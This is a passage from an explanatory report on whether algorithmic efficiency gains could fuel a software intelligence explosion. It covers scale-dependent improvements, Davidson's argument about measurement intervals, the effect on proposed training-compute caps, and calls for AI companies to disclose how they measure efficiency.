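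That conclusion depends on the assumed efficiency rate. If the rate were 10× a year (Ho's best guess for all training) rather than 3×, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a 9% increase would be enough.

### Scale dependence and the case for an explosion

These efficiency rates come from years when training compute was growing fast. If some of the gains came from that growth, r would be lower with compute held fixed. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho describes two corrections to r. Using a faster efficiency rate than the 3× in older analyses raises it, while removing the contribution of growing compute lowers it. Ho thinks an explosion is less likely than before but doesn't rule it out, because AI researchers might find improvements that work well without larger training runs, such as better practice environments for reinforcement learning.

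Forethought's notes explain how scale-dependent gains could support arguments for or against an explosion. The argument against is that efficiency would have improved more slowly in the past if compute had stayed fixed. If research inputs grew equally fast in both cases, using the 13-month halving time at a constant 1e18 FLOP instead of the regression's 8 months would lower r by almost 40%.

The argument in favor is that larger budgets may make new kinds of improvement possible, in which case past rates would not predict future ones well. An explosion that began when companies were training with 1e32 FLOP might use many algorithms that don't help at 1e27. Larger experiments could also make good ideas easier to recognize, because a big gain is noticeable even in a poor implementation. This argument is much weaker as evidence, since nobody knows what those algorithms are or how many exist,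 so it mainly justifies wider uncertainty.

James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss a related problem in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). AI researchers with little compute for experiments would have trouble using small models to identify ideas that help only in large ones, although the Transformer's lead over the LSTM was visible even in tiny experiments.

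The notes also apply the argument to a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 1e24 FLOP. If efficiency improved 3× a year regardless of scale, a run at the cap would have 243 times as much effective compute after five years. If the compute needed for a given level of performance instead halved every 13 months, the run would have about 25 times as much, so the cap would remain effective for longer. The AI 2040 plan would instead let training runs grow to 1e32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought expects that slowing to be difficult, because larger runs would make scale-dependent improvements both more valuable and easier to find.

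### Davidson's argument about measurement intervals

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence weakens the case for an explosion but argues that the effect is probably small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between when an improvement is discovered and when its gain is measured. Davidson guesses that companies measure efficiency every few months against a recent recipe, which leaves little time for compute to grow.

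Davidson illustrates the bias with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 1e25 FLOP and its best 2026 model, using a newer recipe, with 3e25 FLOP. According to the old recipe's scaling curve, matching the 2026 model would take 1e26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would also train a model with the new recipe on the 2025 budget. If the old recipe would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×. This correction reduces the logarithm of the gain, which is what matters for r, by about a quarter.

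Shorter intervals reduce this bias. In the earlier invented example, the gain grows 1.8× with each tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4× a year, measuring the gain a year after the discovery inflates it by 44%, compared with about 9.5% after three months. Comparing recent recipes also excludes older improvements, such as the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM.

However, if every quarter brought a new recipe whose advantage over the previous one grew just as quickly with compute, four errors of 9.5% would compound to the same 44% a year. The argument also applies only to companies' internal measurements. Public estimates such as Ho and colleagues' 3× a year, which Cunningham and colleagues use, compare models over many years and could need a much larger correction.

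Companies could test Davidson's premise by publishing how they calculate efficiency gains, including the age of the reference recipe and the compute used for each model. They would also need to train each new recipe at the previous model's budget and report the gain at both that budget and the new one. If the two gains were nearly equal over several consecutive intervals, Davidson would be right that the correction is small. If most of the gain disappeared at the older budget, current estimates of r would be much too high.

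Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data, including efficiency estimates at several scales. They also want companies to report how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI systems for research, because r depends on how fast these inputs grow. OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves without these details. Kaplan has, however, offered to work with other companies on shared measures for pacing AI development.
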